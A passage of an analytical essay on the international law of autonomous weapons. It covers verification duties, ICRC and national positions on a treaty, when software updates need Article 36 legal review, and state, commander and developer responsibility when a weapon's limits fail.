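Disengaging is the most practical choice for a munition without a link, but the rule is easier to apply to people than to civilian property. Roads, houses and power lines are common wherever people live, so a weapon that avoided all damage to them could rarely attack in a town. Disengaging also depends on detecting civilians. If the software recognises a nearby bus 95 per cent of the time, the weapon will fail to disengage in one such encounter in 20. Opponents who learn the rule can also protect a tank by parking it next to a bus.

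### Whether a commander can decide everything at launch

The ICRC has a stricter view of who must make these legal assessments. As Sari describes its 2026 paper on selected legal issues, the ICRC accepts that machines can carry out some technical tasks but holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful. Before activating the weapon, the user must therefore determine whether every strike it could make, anywhere in the area and at any time during the search, would be lawful. Limits are essential on this view because they reduce the number of situations the user has to foresee.

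Sari objects that the user has no particular object to assess when activating the weapon. The duty of verification applies to the specific vehicle the weapon will hit, and knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the object ahead is one. Part of the duty therefore remains after launch, and the weapon has to carry it out. If the law never allowed a machine to do this, no autonomous weapon could be lawful. Some scholars, including Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not.

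Sari concludes that a machine may perform parts of verification if it can meet the standard the law sets for people. But he adds that people must take part, other things being equal, if they could feasibly verify the target with more confidence. A commander with a reliable radio link therefore can't rely on the geofence and whitelist alone just for convenience.

The disagreement is over whether a good enough forecast about everything in an area can count as verification of one object in it. Over empty sea, the forecast may be nearly as reliable as checking each target. In a town it is much less reliable, so Sari's objection is stronger there. Under either view, small areas and short searches are preferable.

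### Limits, human judgement and a treaty

The ICRC wants binding limits combined with human control. In its August 2026 working paper, it also recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, which would remove some of the hardest decisions, such as whether a man in civilian clothes is fighting (ICRC, 2026). Restricting targets to military objectives by nature would also exclude houses and bridges, which become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. Neither measure fully protects the surrendering crew, because a weapon aimed at the tank can kill the people beside it.

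The United States relies on existing law and human judgement. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". At the November conference, it preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Türkiye said that the September report's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript.

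There is a reasonable case for this position. Existing law already covers all four attacks in the table, and the difficulty is in applying it. A treaty that allowed every weapon to search for 20 minutes would be too permissive in a town and perhaps too strict at sea. The weakness is that each government decides for itself what level of judgement is appropriate, and outsiders have few ways to check.

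Campaigners want a treaty that turns the recommended measures into obligations. The December draft said that states "should" conduct legal reviews and testing, among other measures, in addition to meeting their legal obligations. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) proposes deleting the phrase about existing obligations and making the text legally binding. JURIST reports that, by the campaign's count, 98 states support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Governments can easily abandon recommendations, as the shrinking UN text showed. But a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and inspectors would still need a way to confirm that a weapon's limits were locked.

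Several scholars hold that limits can be enough in some settings, but the settings on which they agree are very narrow. Sari cites William Boothby, who doubts that autonomous attack decisions can comply with the law for the foreseeable future except in unusual places without civilians. Daniele Amoroso accepts a proportionality assessment made in advance only for weapons that cannot loiter and that carry out preplanned attacks. The sea example meets Boothby's condition but fails Amoroso's, because the Harpy loiters.

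Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks the debate focuses too much on the final moments of targeting. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026), he treats the weapon as part of a system of people, machines and institutional rules. This view is useful for assessing limits, because whether a geofence protects a school may depend less on the weapon than on whether someone reported the school to the person drawing the boundary.

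### When an update needs a new legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to review each new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article does not mention software updates, and it does not require states to publish their reviews or give an outside body the power to check them.

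A review can attach conditions to the weapon's use, though it does not decide whether each later strike is lawful. A kernel can enforce some of these conditions, such as a ban on attacks over land or a maximum search time, but not a requirement that the commander expect no civilians in the area.

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 recommends a review when a modification has a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The draft does not define "significant". A plausible reading would give these results:

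| Update | Is a new legal review needed? |
|---|---|
| A radio fix that does not affect targeting | Probably not |
| A retrained classifier | Yes, if its errors change significantly |
| A higher search speed | Probably, if the weapon covers much more ground |
| A new class on the whitelist | Yes |
| A longer maximum search | Yes, unless the first review covered it |

The retrained classifier is the hardest case. In the earlier example, a rise in the misidentification rate from 1 to 3 per cent tripled the expected number of wrong attacks, which should count as significant. But developers can find such a rise only by testing, so they have to test every version before anyone can decide whether it needs a legal review.

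A state could make this routine by ordering a review whenever the false-alarm rate on the frozen test set exceeds a fixed value. This would work best for large changes, because the test set would need several thousand different civilian vehicles to show that a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent was unlikely to be due to chance.

A legal review has to consider whether the weapon can distinguish its targets. That ability depends largely on the part of the software that changes most often, so approving the envelope once doesn't settle the legal question.

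The United States has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, three years before the protocol, and does so separately from the senior review of autonomous weapons. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) propose making review continuous. They point out that gathering the evidence for a review can take longer than developing the next version. If a review begins only when a weapon is ready for deployment and finds a defect, developers may also have to rework every later version built on that weapon.

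They recommend placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, to give advice at the company's discretion. An adviser could, for example, warn early that a planned training set contains too few ambulances. This would probably save time, but an adviser who has spent months helping to design a weapon should not also approve it. A company free to ignore the advice may also do so near a deadline.

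Runtime assurance can also help reviewers. The Lieber Institute article describes it as a concrete technical way to meet legal expectations of predictability and control. It also warns that proprietary algorithms limit how closely the government can examine companies' software. A purchase contract could address this by requiring the manufacturer to provide test results and access to the classifier with every version.

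The UN group's latest wording may widen the range of updates that need legal review. According to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the September report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas an earlier draft required the components to be functionally integrated. Under the looser wording, a separate reconnaissance drone that supplies target data might count as part of the weapon, so retraining the drone's software could also require legal review. The article questions whether the group intended this.

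### Who answers when a limit fails

Whether a weapon stayed within its limits doesn't determine whether an attack was lawful. If a munition drifts 20 metres outside its geofence and destroys an enemy tank in an empty field, it has broken a condition of its approval but probably not the laws of war. A commander can't defend an attack on a surrendering crew just by showing that the weapon stayed within its limits.

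The state bears the broadest responsibility. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, it is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Victims don't have to prove which programmer made a mistake, but there still has to be a violation. If everyone took all feasible precautions and the weapon failed unforeseeably, there may be no violation. A state that fielded an inadequately tested version would find it harder to argue that none occurred.

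Criminal responsibility is much narrower. Grave breaches of the protocol's rules on attacks must be wilful, and for a disproportionate attack the person must also know that the harm will be excessive. An ordinary programming error does not meet that standard. Commanders can also be responsible for failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates, but it is doubtful whether a munition can count as a subordinate. Prosecutors would therefore usually have to examine what particular people knew and did:

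- **The commander** may be responsible for deliberately drawing a boundary around a crowded market and sending a weapon that will attack the people there.
- **The crew** may be responsible for removing a limit if they know that the weapon will then attack civilians.
- **The approving official** may be responsible for releasing a version despite test results showing that it will attack civilian vehicles.
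- **The developer** is unlikely to face criminal charges for an honest mistake. Victims might sue the company, although national law may protect military contractors.

The December draft from the GGE on LAWS says that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines and that states must ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomes the statement about machines. The wording prevents a government from blaming the software, but it does not specify who should be held accountable when several people each made a small mistake.

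Repeated failures make individual responsibility easier to establish. The first time a weapon with a new classifier attacks a civilian van, the commander may have had no reason to expect it. If records then link the attack to that version of the classifier and the commander keeps launching weapons that use it over the same roads, the next attack is much harder to call an unforeseeable error.
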